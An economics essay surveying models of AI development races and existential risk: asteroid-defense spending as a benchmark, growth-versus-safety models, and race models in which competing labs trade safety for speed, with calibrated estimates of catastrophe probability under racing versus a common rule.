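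A country still needs partners for expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion program that would also lower the risk by 0.1 points. On their conservative figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the country should not fund it alone, but a coalition that split the cost should. If we extend their arithmetic, the program would save about 4.8 million people outside the United States in expectation. Other governments would find it worth paying the remaining $354 billion if they valued each of those lives at only about $145,000.

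### What countries spend on asteroid defense

Chevalier looks for evidence in asteroid defense, where governments have already had to decide how much to spend. A large asteroid could kill everyone, as AI might. A smaller one could destroy a city, and astronomers may not know which city until very late. A country that learns to deflect asteroids therefore protects other countries too.

The United States has done most of the work on protecting Earth from asteroids. In 2005, Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 meters or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth but was big enough to destroy a city.

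Chevalier calculates the value of a life that this spending implies. An asteroid that might end civilization has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of arriving each year. The chance for a city-killer is 1 in 20,000, but the United States covers only 2% of the Earth's surface. The combined risk to the country is about 2.4 in a million per year. She guesses that NASA's work has permanently halved this risk, which lowers it by 12 in a million over ten years. Among 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives in expectation. Her generous estimate of the total cost is $3 billion, so the United States spent about $0.75 million per American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would justify.

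The estimate is rough. It counts a city-killer that hits the United States as if it killed every American, which makes the program look more effective and the implied value of a life too low. Leaving out city-killers raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still only a sixth of Jones's benchmark. Chevalier points out that the estimate might also be too low because early spending may have achieved more than later spending would, DART may have worked better than NASA had reason to expect, and monitoring will keep costing money. She thinks spending is probably low even after allowing for these reasons.

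Free riding can't account for most of the American shortfall. Chevalier's calculation leaves out every foreign life, so it compares actual spending with what a purely self-interested United States should spend. Americans also couldn't count on someone else to pay, because Europe was the only other large spender and paid less. If the larger asteroids would kill all eight billion people on Earth, the same $3 billion implies a value of only about $50,000 per life. Free riding could help explain the gap between that figure and $0.75 million, but not the gap between $0.75 million and $7.5 million.

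Chevalier offers two explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case Jones's method overstates what the public wants. Or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether governments are spending enough on a very unlikely event. The polling she cites fits the second explanation better. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of American adults said that asteroid defense should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% said that NASA shouldn't do it. But approval in a survey doesn't show how much people would pay. If voters can't judge the danger, even a single world government might spend too little, and dividing power among countries would be only part of the problem.

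The pattern across countries looks more like free riding. Europe's Hera mission, which will inspect the asteroid that DART hit, cost about $398 million over several years. On a generous estimate, the European Union spends half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States. European incomes and estimates of the value of life are also about half as high, so Chevalier concludes that the two fall short by a similar margin. Other countries spend almost nothing and get the protection anyway, although many are also poor and would spend less for that reason alone.

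AI is likely to be a harder case. NASA knows what a successful asteroid deflection looks like, but researchers have no comparably well-defined way to remove the risk from AI. The public will also find it harder to judge whether governments are doing enough, because experts disagree about the probability of disaster. When Chevalier wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had kept planetary defense in the 2026 budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

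Countries can also make money from AI, so limiting it can mean giving up income. Europe and the United States cooperate on asteroids, and NASA has appointed scientists to the Hera team, but no country gives up income by helping to deflect an asteroid. If rich countries pay for AI safety research, Chevalier expects others to free ride on it. If the United States instead restricts its own AI development, she fears that countries with more to gain from quick growth may respond in ways that raise the risk and partly offset the restriction's benefit.

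## Results that assume future policy will be optimal

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run. If they are right, a race that speeds up progress could do more good than harm. Part of their argument holds without any policy, but the rest assumes a planner who spends the right amount on safety as society gets richer.

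### Less time at each level of danger

In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. They call this state risk, because the danger comes from technology that already exists. Nuclear weapons raise the hazard rate and vaccines lower it. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is exp(−X).

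If technology passes through each level once, the risk can be added up by level instead of by year:

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Moving through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the risk there. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a stretch that lasts 50 years adds 0.05 to X, while one that lasts 25 years adds only 0.025.

Faster progress can therefore make the next few years more dangerous and still lower the total risk of catastrophe. If technology stagnates in this model, the yearly risk stays constant, and any constant risk above zero eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

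Speed helps only if the hazard eventually falls toward zero. Otherwise X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. This first model does not explain why the hazard would fall. For speed to help, protective technologies must also arrive sooner, along with the dangerous ones.

### How a richer planner buys safety

To explain why the hazard might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner. Technology sets the most that society could consume, and the planner chooses the fraction x that it actually consumes. The rest pays for safety. Consumption is C = A·x, and the hazard rate is

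δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β,

where δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. In their worked example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves and so does the hazard.

Consuming 1% more raises utility in proportion to C·u′(C). It also raises the hazard by β percent and so endangers the whole future, whose value is V. Once the planner starts spending on safety, the two effects balance:

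C · u′(C) = β · δ · V.

With risk aversion γ, the left side equals C^(1−γ), which shrinks as people get richer if γ is above 1. V meanwhile rises toward a ceiling, so the planner has to push δ toward zero. Earlier, when people are poorer and the future is worth less to them, the planner gives up nothing for safety and the hazard rises with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

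In the worked example, technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2% and risk aversion is 1.5. The hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises to about 0.18% over the next 25 years and then slowly declines. In the long run, it falls by 0.4% a year, and so much of the growth goes to safety that consumption rises by only 0.8% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving from today onward is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

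Optimal policy strengthens the case for speed in two ways. It can make X finite, so that faster progress can reduce it. Expecting faster growth also makes the future more valuable to the planner, which justifies stricter safety policy now. The result holds at any conventional discount rate, so the planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future, but it does require γ above 1. With log utility, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep its total finite, so catastrophe is certain even under the best policy.

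### When development itself is the danger

A nuclear arsenal poses state risk, meaning that it is dangerous for as long as it exists. Other dangers arise only when people develop something new. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call these transition risk and give the examples of a frontier virology lab and an AI with unknown but immediate effects. Stopping development eliminates transition risk but leaves state risk in place.

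AI has both kinds of risk, as the economist Li Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions for as long as it is in use. Training a stronger model adds a separate risk, because nobody yet knows its properties.

How speed affects transition risk depends on an exponent, ζ. If the yearly hazard is proportional to Ȧ^ζ, doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time spent at each level of A. When ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, the total risk from reaching a given level is the same at any speed. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

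Under optimal policy, faster progress can lower total risk even when ζ is above 1, because the planner responds by spending more on safety. Suppose ζ is 2, α is adjusted to keep the baseline of the worked example unchanged, and technology briefly advances at double speed after safety spending has begun. If policy doesn't respond, the risk over that stretch of progress doubles. With the optimal response, it falls by about a third. But the planner does this by cutting everyone's consumption by 43% for as long as the burst lasts, which is hard to imagine in a race. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula understates the cost of making simultaneous experiments safe. Some measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, protect against many experiments at once, but others, such as safety equipment, have to be bought for each lab.

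The December 2025 version shifts the emphasis from acceleration to the safest speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write in the abstract that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They explain why in a passage from this version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary. If transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, the safest speed is finite, but any state risk keeps it above zero.

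A safest speed above zero can still be slower than today's. If transition risk rises with the square of speed, the safest speed is today's speed multiplied by

√(state risk / transition risk),

with both risks measured at today's speed. In a 2020 comment under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold 2019), the forum post in which Aschenbrenner announced the first draft, Trammell guessed that most of the current hazard comes from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles. He used 80% as an illustration. With that split, the safest speed is twice today's. If 80% of the hazard came from new development instead, it would be half. 2PM concludes from the paper that slowing down usually increases the danger, but that depends on which split is right.

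### A counterexample with a fixed safety schedule

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also construct a case where acceleration is disastrous. The hazard is technology times a safety index,

δ = A · x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2).

Here x stands for policies and tools that improve with time, however fast technology advances, and a lower x means more safety. If technology follows A = (1 + t)^k, the cumulative risk is

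X = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt,

which equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and is infinite otherwise.

| Speed of technology, k | Cumulative risk | Chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no progress) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 0 |

Raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the chance of survival from 14% to zero. When k is 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that a catastrophe is certain eventually. Stagnation is now the safest path, because it improves safety without slowing progress in protection.

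The result reverses if safety depends on the level of technology instead of the date. If x is A^(−4), which gives the same schedule as before when k is 0.5, raising k to 1.5 increases the chance of survival from 14% to 75%.

Real safety measures depend on both the passage of time and the level of technology. Laws and institutions take time to build, and in *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) give this as one reason to scale up a dangerous technology slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a "pacing problem" in which digital technologies already develop faster than the rules and social norms that govern them. But Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could a few years ago. If he is right, at least some safety depends on the level of technology.

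In Gan's calculations, the effect of a delay depends heavily on what researchers do with the extra time. His scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that an 18-month period of unrestricted AI development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Rules that reserve computing power for customers and safety research stretch the period to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the delay raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. Under ten different sets of assumptions about how safety research might work, the same rules lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 points.

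In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if it produces no useful research, because computing power keeps growing and the lab later moves through the most dangerous levels faster. This assumes that the risk of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. If rushing makes advances more dangerous, catching up quickly after the pause could add risk.

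### Is a race a severe and lasting failure?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that much of the benefit of growth in their 2024 result comes from bringing strict regulation forward, so the result isn't a case against regulating risky technology. They acknowledge that if policy is not optimal, the benefit of acceleration may be "reduced or even overturned", but maintain that slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough to outweigh this potentially large benefit". Some readers have drawn a simpler lesson. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, please!, discusses the paper and ends by warning that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all.

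In the worked example, the ten-year leap lowers X by only 0.011, so a race that produced the leap but added a one-time extinction risk of about 1.1% would cancel the whole gain. It would take a larger added risk to cancel the gain if existing technology were more dangerous or if the race raised growth permanently.

Carl Shulman had a more basic objection to the first draft. In a passage that another reader quoted under leopold's post, he writes that supposing a global collective decision "is assuming away approximately all of the problem." He argues that a world that made such decisions would have no nuclear arsenals. Rivals build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and they still fear it when they get richer. *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version written with Trammell's input, accepts that optimal policy is a "best case" for coordination.

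However, free riding among governments doesn't reverse the result by itself. If the planner in the worked example is split into four equal blocs that each count only their own people, the blocs start spending on safety about 70 years from now instead of 25, and the hazard is eventually about three times as high as under the planner. By a rough calculation, the chance of survival drops from 65% to about 30%. But the blocs still buy more safety as they get richer, so the hazard still falls toward zero and a leap forward still lowers the total risk.

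A race does more damage if it breaks the link between wealth and safety. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* made this distinction, worrying less about underinvestment in safety than about competition between states. In the extreme case, no competitor ever gives up anything for safety because each is afraid of losing. Then x stays at 1, the hazard grows with technology and catastrophe is certain. Acceleration can bring the catastrophe closer, though it cannot lower the chance of long-run survival, which is already zero. With the numbers in the worked example, catastrophe becomes more likely than not within about 130 years if growth is 2% a year, and within about 80 years if it is 4%.

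Danger from rivals can also weaken an actor's reasons to be careful. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes how a higher extinction risk makes societies more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. If an actor discounts the future by 2% a year and expects rivals to add a constant hazard of 5% a year, it values a steady stream of future benefits at less than a third of their value without that hazard.

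The argument about shorter exposure doesn't assume a planner, but a race may not meet the argument's conditions. A lab that moves researchers and computing power from safety to capabilities brings the danger forward and delays the protection, as in the counterexample. If much of the risk comes from rushed development, the argument fails even when protection keeps pace with the danger.

A race could also be short by historical standards. The planner in the worked example spends nothing on safety for the next 25 years, so the good outcome depends on what later governments do, but in Gan's scenario the dangerous period lasts 18 months. AI might make society richer much faster than the 2% a year in the worked example, but governments would then have to use the new wealth to improve safety within months, while the race was still going on.

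## Races for first place and the safety they give up

The blocs in the divided models had no reason to care who arrived first. A prize for arriving first gives them that reason, and a competitor can speed up by giving up some safety, because precautions take time and resources.

### A race between two teams

Several later models of AI races build on a short technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*, which the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not work, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The expected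 payoffs are

winner: s

every other team: (1 − e) · s

where s is the winner's safety level and e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A planner who adds up these payoffs would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions in this model is a worse place in the race. Jones's planner accepted some danger in exchange for growth, but in this model danger comes only from rivalry.

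Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 0.6. If both choose complete safety, A wins and gets 1, while B gets 0.4. But B could overtake A by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which would give it almost 0.7. To stay ahead, A has to lower its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the danger to B. If A's safety is s, B must go just below s − 0.3 to win, so B prefers to lose when

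(1 − 0.6) · s ≥ s − 0.3.

This holds if s is 0.5 or less, so A chooses 0.5. B could still win at a safety level just below 0.2, but it would then get slightly less than the 0.2 it gets by losing. The chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, and both teams get half of what complete safety would have given them.

In general, a winner with a lead of Δ over the runner-up chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if the lead is larger than e. If A's lead were 0.6 instead of 0.3, or if e were 0.3 instead of 0.6, A could take every precaution and still win.

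### More teams, more hostility and more information

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that capability matters much more than precautions, so a team gains little by skimping. They solve the model under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
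|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When nobody knows any team's capability, each of n identical teams wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has, and winning is worth e·s more than losing. The cut costs the team ε/n, because its own safety matters to it only if it wins. The gain and the cost are equal when

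s = μ/(e · n),

and teams choose complete safety if this is 1 or more. So an additional rival doesn't make corner-cutting more useful. It makes corner-cutting cheaper, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about how safe its own AI would be.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, adding teams makes the race more dangerous by narrowing the gap between the top two, which averages μ/(n + 1). Adding teams can make the race safer only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With e at 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ is above about 3.8. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that more labs make each lab race harder.

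Hostility between teams always increases the danger in this model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by having all teams pledge in advance to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. The pledge reduces hostility because a losing team minds losing less when some of the winnings go to something it values.

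Suppose A and B each pledge to donate half of the prize, and regard a rival's victory as 60% as bad as a disaster but a donation as only 20% as bad. Effective enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.33, and A's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Even with half the prize donated, A's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81 and B's from 0.2 to 0.54. The pledge takes effect only if every team signs, so no team has to commit before the others. However, the winner might not pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such profits may be able to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

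Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that teams are safest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Knowledge is dangerous mainly in close races, where the leader can see that it has no room for precautions. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers really were this ignorant, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is a poor description of companies that can test each other's released models, even if outsiders don't know what a company has in-house. Keeping capabilities secret could also backfire, because it makes trust harder to build.

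### Speed and safety from the same budget

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team cannot change its capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University, has firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Devoting more resources to safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, but it slows the firm down and so reduces its chance of reaching AGI first.

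They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms shift some of it from safety to speed. Firms race at an expected loss only when the number of competitors is above a critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the danger on one side of that critical number and lowers it on the other.

A simpler model, which is not theirs, reproduces all of these results. Let n firms share a fixed pool of resources equally, and let each put a share x of its part into speed. The rate at which a firm reaches AGI is proportional to what it spends on speed. If it arrives first, the probability of catastrophe is also x. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the others get nothing. A catastrophe costs every firm 1, including any firm that had dropped out of the race. The firms discount the future at a tenth of the rate at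 which AGI would arrive if the whole pool went into speed. In equilibrium:

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | A firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Chance of catastrophe with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | +0.71 | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | +0.17 | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | −0.13 | 28% |
| 10 | 29% | −0.22 | 31% |

A firm without rivals hurries only because it would rather have the prize sooner. Rivals give it another reason to hurry, since they could win the prize first. They also make its safety spending less protective, because that spending matters only if the firm wins, and a rival's AGI might cause the catastrophe instead.

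#### Racing at a loss

The critical number of firms in this example is three. With five, each firm's expected payoff at the start of the race is −0.09, and all five would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that dropped out alone would get −0.19. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe harms firms whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

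The five firms could do much better under a common rule, a single limit that binds every competitor and maximizes their joint payoff. It would lower the share spent on speed from 27% to 6% and raise each firm's expected payoff to +0.05. A planner who also counted the public's losses might want the firms to go even slower.

The critical number of firms depends on how much a catastrophe would cost a firm relative to the prize. If a catastrophe costs ten times as much as the prize, three firms already race at a loss. If it costs a tenth as much, the critical number is 12. Nobody has measured this ratio for real AI companies, so we can't tell from the theory whether today's handful of leading labs is above or below the critical number.

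According to UChicago Harris, the result could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions in AI. A firm that races only because others do would welcome a rule that slowed everyone. Bueno de Mesquita says that such calls need not reflect public-minded restraint. These calls are weak evidence for the model because a firm that mainly wanted to keep out new competitors might ask for the same rules.

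#### When more resources help

Extra resources make AGI arrive sooner whatever the firms do, so firms care less about their own influence over the date. When there are only one or two firms, AGI is good for them on average, and they spend on speed partly to get it earlier. If it is coming soon anyway, they can put a larger share of their spending into safety. When there are five or ten firms, AGI is bad for them on average. The wish to postpone it is one of their few reasons to limit spending on speed, and extra resources weaken that reason.

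This is why Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors don't recommend restricting computing power in every case. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both speed and safety. In the table, going from five firms to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 27% to 22%, and giving those two firms ten times the resources lowers it to 20%. With five firms, the same increase in resources would raise the chance slightly. The effect of resources also depends on what makes AI safe. In the simple model, the danger depends on the share of resources that goes into speed. If a given amount of safety work were enough no matter how fast a firm moved, extra resources would help in more cases.

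A firm can also help by committing itself to caution, if its rivals believe it. In the example with two firms, one could promise to cut its speed share from 22% to 18%. The other would then cut its own from 22% to 21%, because it faces less pressure. Both firms gain, but the one that promises gains only 2%, while its rival gains 31%. Each would therefore prefer that the other promised first, and neither has much incentive to make a promise that is costly to prove.

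Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors see some merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. It might reach AGI more safely than a company would, and they say it also encourages private firms to be more careful. Firms may not respond that way, though, because a public project is also one more competitor. Political pressure to win would remove the project's main advantage.

### A planner and a race in the same economy

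Currie puts a race like Armstrong and colleagues' into Jones's economy, where a social planner also faces a tradeoff between growth and danger. Two teams each choose how many years to use AI, and one has a head start equivalent to Δ years of use. The winner's choice determines growth and danger for everyone. The loser gets 1 − b of the winner's consumption. Currie mostly sets b at 0.2 to 0.3, noting that Japan, which lost the Second World War, still had 77% of America's income per person by 1980.

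With log utility, growth of 10% and a hazard rate of 1%, the planner uses AI for 40 years, as in *The A.I. Dilemma*. The leading team would also like to stop after 40 years, and it can if the other team would rather lose than overtake it. According to Currie's formula, with b at 0.3, stopping then requires a head start of 3.6 years. With half that head start, the leader has to use AI for 139 years to discourage its rival, and the chance of survival falls from 67% to 25%. Expected utility is then 4.9, compared with 6.7 under the planner and 6 in a world that never uses AI. The rival eventually gives up because growth has made both teams rich and therefore cautious.

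But the formula leaves out the growth that the follower would get from its additional years of AI. At the planner's optimum, the growth from one more year of AI is worth as much as the danger it adds, so the few extra years needed to overtake do the follower almost no net harm. If the leader stops at 40 years with a head start of 3.6, the follower will overtake, because its expected utility is 6.70 if it does and 6.46 if it loses.

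With the growth included, the leader needs a head start of about 29 years to match the planner's choice and still win. That is nearly three quarters of all the AI use the planner would allow. With a head start of 1.8 years, the leader uses AI for 239 years, and the chance of survival is 9%.

Currie also notes that a more dangerous technology can lead to a better outcome, and this remains true after the correction. With the same head start of 1.8 years and a hazard rate slightly above 5%, the follower no longer finds overtaking worthwhile even if the leader uses no AI. Nobody uses AI, everyone survives, and expected utility is 6, compared with 2.7 at a hazard rate of 1%. Currie concludes that informing people about the risk could be especially valuable, since they must know about it to be deterred. He adds that if teams disagree about a very large risk, one of them may badly underestimate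 it and go ahead.

In Currie's richer model, where the teams also decide how much to spend on computing power and safety, the leader can also discourage its rival from racing by spending more on safety, which makes losing less frightening for the rival. He imagines China agreeing not to race if the United States takes extra precautions. The leader may then spend more on safety than a planner would, although AGI still arrives sooner and the risk is higher than under the planner.

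### What happens when rivals can respond

In these races, each competitor chooses its level of speed or safety only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams gradually lowering their safety in response to one another, but they calculate only where the process ends. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, note that a static race cannot be used to study what rivals can observe or whether they can coordinate over time. A firm that sees its rival stop may stop as well, and a firm that expects this response has more reason to stop first.

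*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously. Restraint is harder to sustain when the firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats in secret can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Information about a rival's capabilities may therefore have the opposite effect from the one it has in *Racing to the Precipice*.

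Competitors can also learn from each other's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can push firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long because each would rather let a rival experiment. In a race with a single decision and no learning, firms can deploy too early but not too late.

Repetition changes the incentives too. Ann and Ben both used AI on their take-home exam because each gained 1 point by switching. Suppose they sat a similar exam every week, and if either cheated, both would use AI from then on. A student who switched would gain 1 point this week but lose 3 points in every later week. Each would write an honest paper as long as a point next week was worth at least a quarter of a point today. AI companies also compete repeatedly, with each new generation of models. But this restraint requires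 another round, and if the first AGI settles the contest for good, nobody can punish the winner afterwards.

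## A calibrated estimate of how much faster racing labs go than under a common rule

The race models so far use abstract units, so we can't use them to estimate how many months a race saves or how much danger the extra speed adds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models a race in calendar time. The race is still one-shot, so each lab picks one pace and keeps to it. In the main case, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

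### How capability, safety and danger build up

Each lab's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the lab does with it. The lab divides that power among its customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the split is 45%, 50% and 5%. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of this takeoff period to 1 at the end, and it grows at the speed

Ḟ = φ(F) · √(x·K),

where K is the lab's computing power, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of that research. AI helps with AI research, so φ rises tenfold over the period. At full speed, a lab needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and 3 months for the second.

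To slow down much, a lab has to drastically cut the share of its computing power that goes to research. Halving that share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only four months, because of the square root and because the lab reaches each later stage with more chips. To arrive in 69 months instead of 18, it has to cut the share to 0.06%. That is less extreme than it sounds, because computing power grows about 2,900-fold over that time, so 0.06% of it at the end is about 1.7 times all the lab had at the start.

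Safety research meanwhile builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the hazard rate:

λ = (h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ) · exp(−S).

Here h(F) is the state risk from having a model of capability F in use, and k(F)·Ḟ is the transition risk from training a stronger one. At full speed, each contributes half of the total. A lab that uses 5% of its computing power for safety research adds 0.086 to S every month, and a year of that work reduces the danger of every later model to 36% of what it would otherwise be. Adding up λ over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

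As in Jones's models, rushing does not make a given advance more dangerous. Slowing down helps only by giving safety researchers more time to learn, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer.

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. At the racing pace, the extra knowledge lowers H by about 0.108 and the longer exposure raises it by about 0.026, so V is about 0.083, or 8.3% a month. One more month would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. At much slower paces V is far smaller, because safety knowledge has already removed most of the danger.

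### When a lab accepts another month of delay

Each lab has a business worth B, which it keeps if no catastrophe happens, and a chance at a prize worth Π. Lab n's payoff is

Uₙ = exp(−H̄) · exp(−rTₙ) · (B + Π·pₙ),

where H̄ is the average of the labs' cumulative hazards, Tₙ is the lab's arrival date, r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and pₙ is its chance of winning the prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. In the main case Π is three times B, which makes the prize half of what the three labs are worth together.

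A lab that arrives early is more likely to win but not certain to, because customers can switch to a later model. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ). With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by 2.5, and a lab one year ahead of each of two rivals wins 55% of the time.

Suppose that all three labs move at the same pace and one of them considers taking a month longer. Discounting lowers its expected payoff by 0.25%. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by 1.7 percentage points, and since the prize is worth 3B and the lab's total expected payoff is 2B, this lowers the payoff by another 2.5%. The extra month makes the lab's own AI safer by V, but only a third of the industry's danger comes from this lab, so everyone's chance of survival improves by V/3. The lab takes the month if V/3 is at least the combined loss of 2.75%, which means that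 V must be at least 8.3%.

If all three labs wait together, nobody's odds change and the full V counts, so another month is worthwhile as long as V is above 0.25%. In general, with π for the prize's share of the industry's value, the conditions for accepting another month are

racing lab: V ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π

common rule: V ≥ r.

The racing lab's threshold is 33 times as high. Gan finds the pace at which V reaches each threshold:

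| | Share of computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, delay limited to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

According to the payoff formula, the common rule would more than triple each lab's expected payoff. Waiting 51 more months reduces the payoff by about 12%, but the lab's chance of surviving to collect it rises from 25% to 94%.

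Adding labs makes each one race harder, because each counts a smaller part of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors found a similar effect when they split a fixed pool of resources among more firms, but here each additional lab brings its own chips. Gan assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. If each new lab instead adds danger, labs may race less hard once there are more than three, but total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one lab to five.

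### The prize and the uncounted danger

Racing labs hurry because speed helps them win the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger that its research adds. To see how much each reason matters, Gan removes them separately. If a lottery awarded the prize, speed would no longer help anyone win it. Labs could also be imagined to count all the danger from their own research. The four combinations give these chances of catastrophe, with the research share in brackets:

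| | Labs count a third of the danger they add | Labs count all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed helps win the prize | 75% (50%) | 33% (3.1%) |
| A lottery awards the prize | 12% (0.33%) | 5.8% (0.06%) |

Adding only the lottery to the race lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If labs already count all the danger, adding the lottery lowers the risk from 33% to 5.8%, which closes 39% of the same gap. The average of these two shares is 65%.

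The order in which we remove the two reasons matters because their effects multiply. Arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75% to a lab, mostly because of the prize, and because the lab counts only a third of the danger, the V needed to outweigh that reward triples. Once either reason is removed, the other has much less effect. The claim that "the prize causes 91% of the extra risk" is therefore true for only one order of removal.

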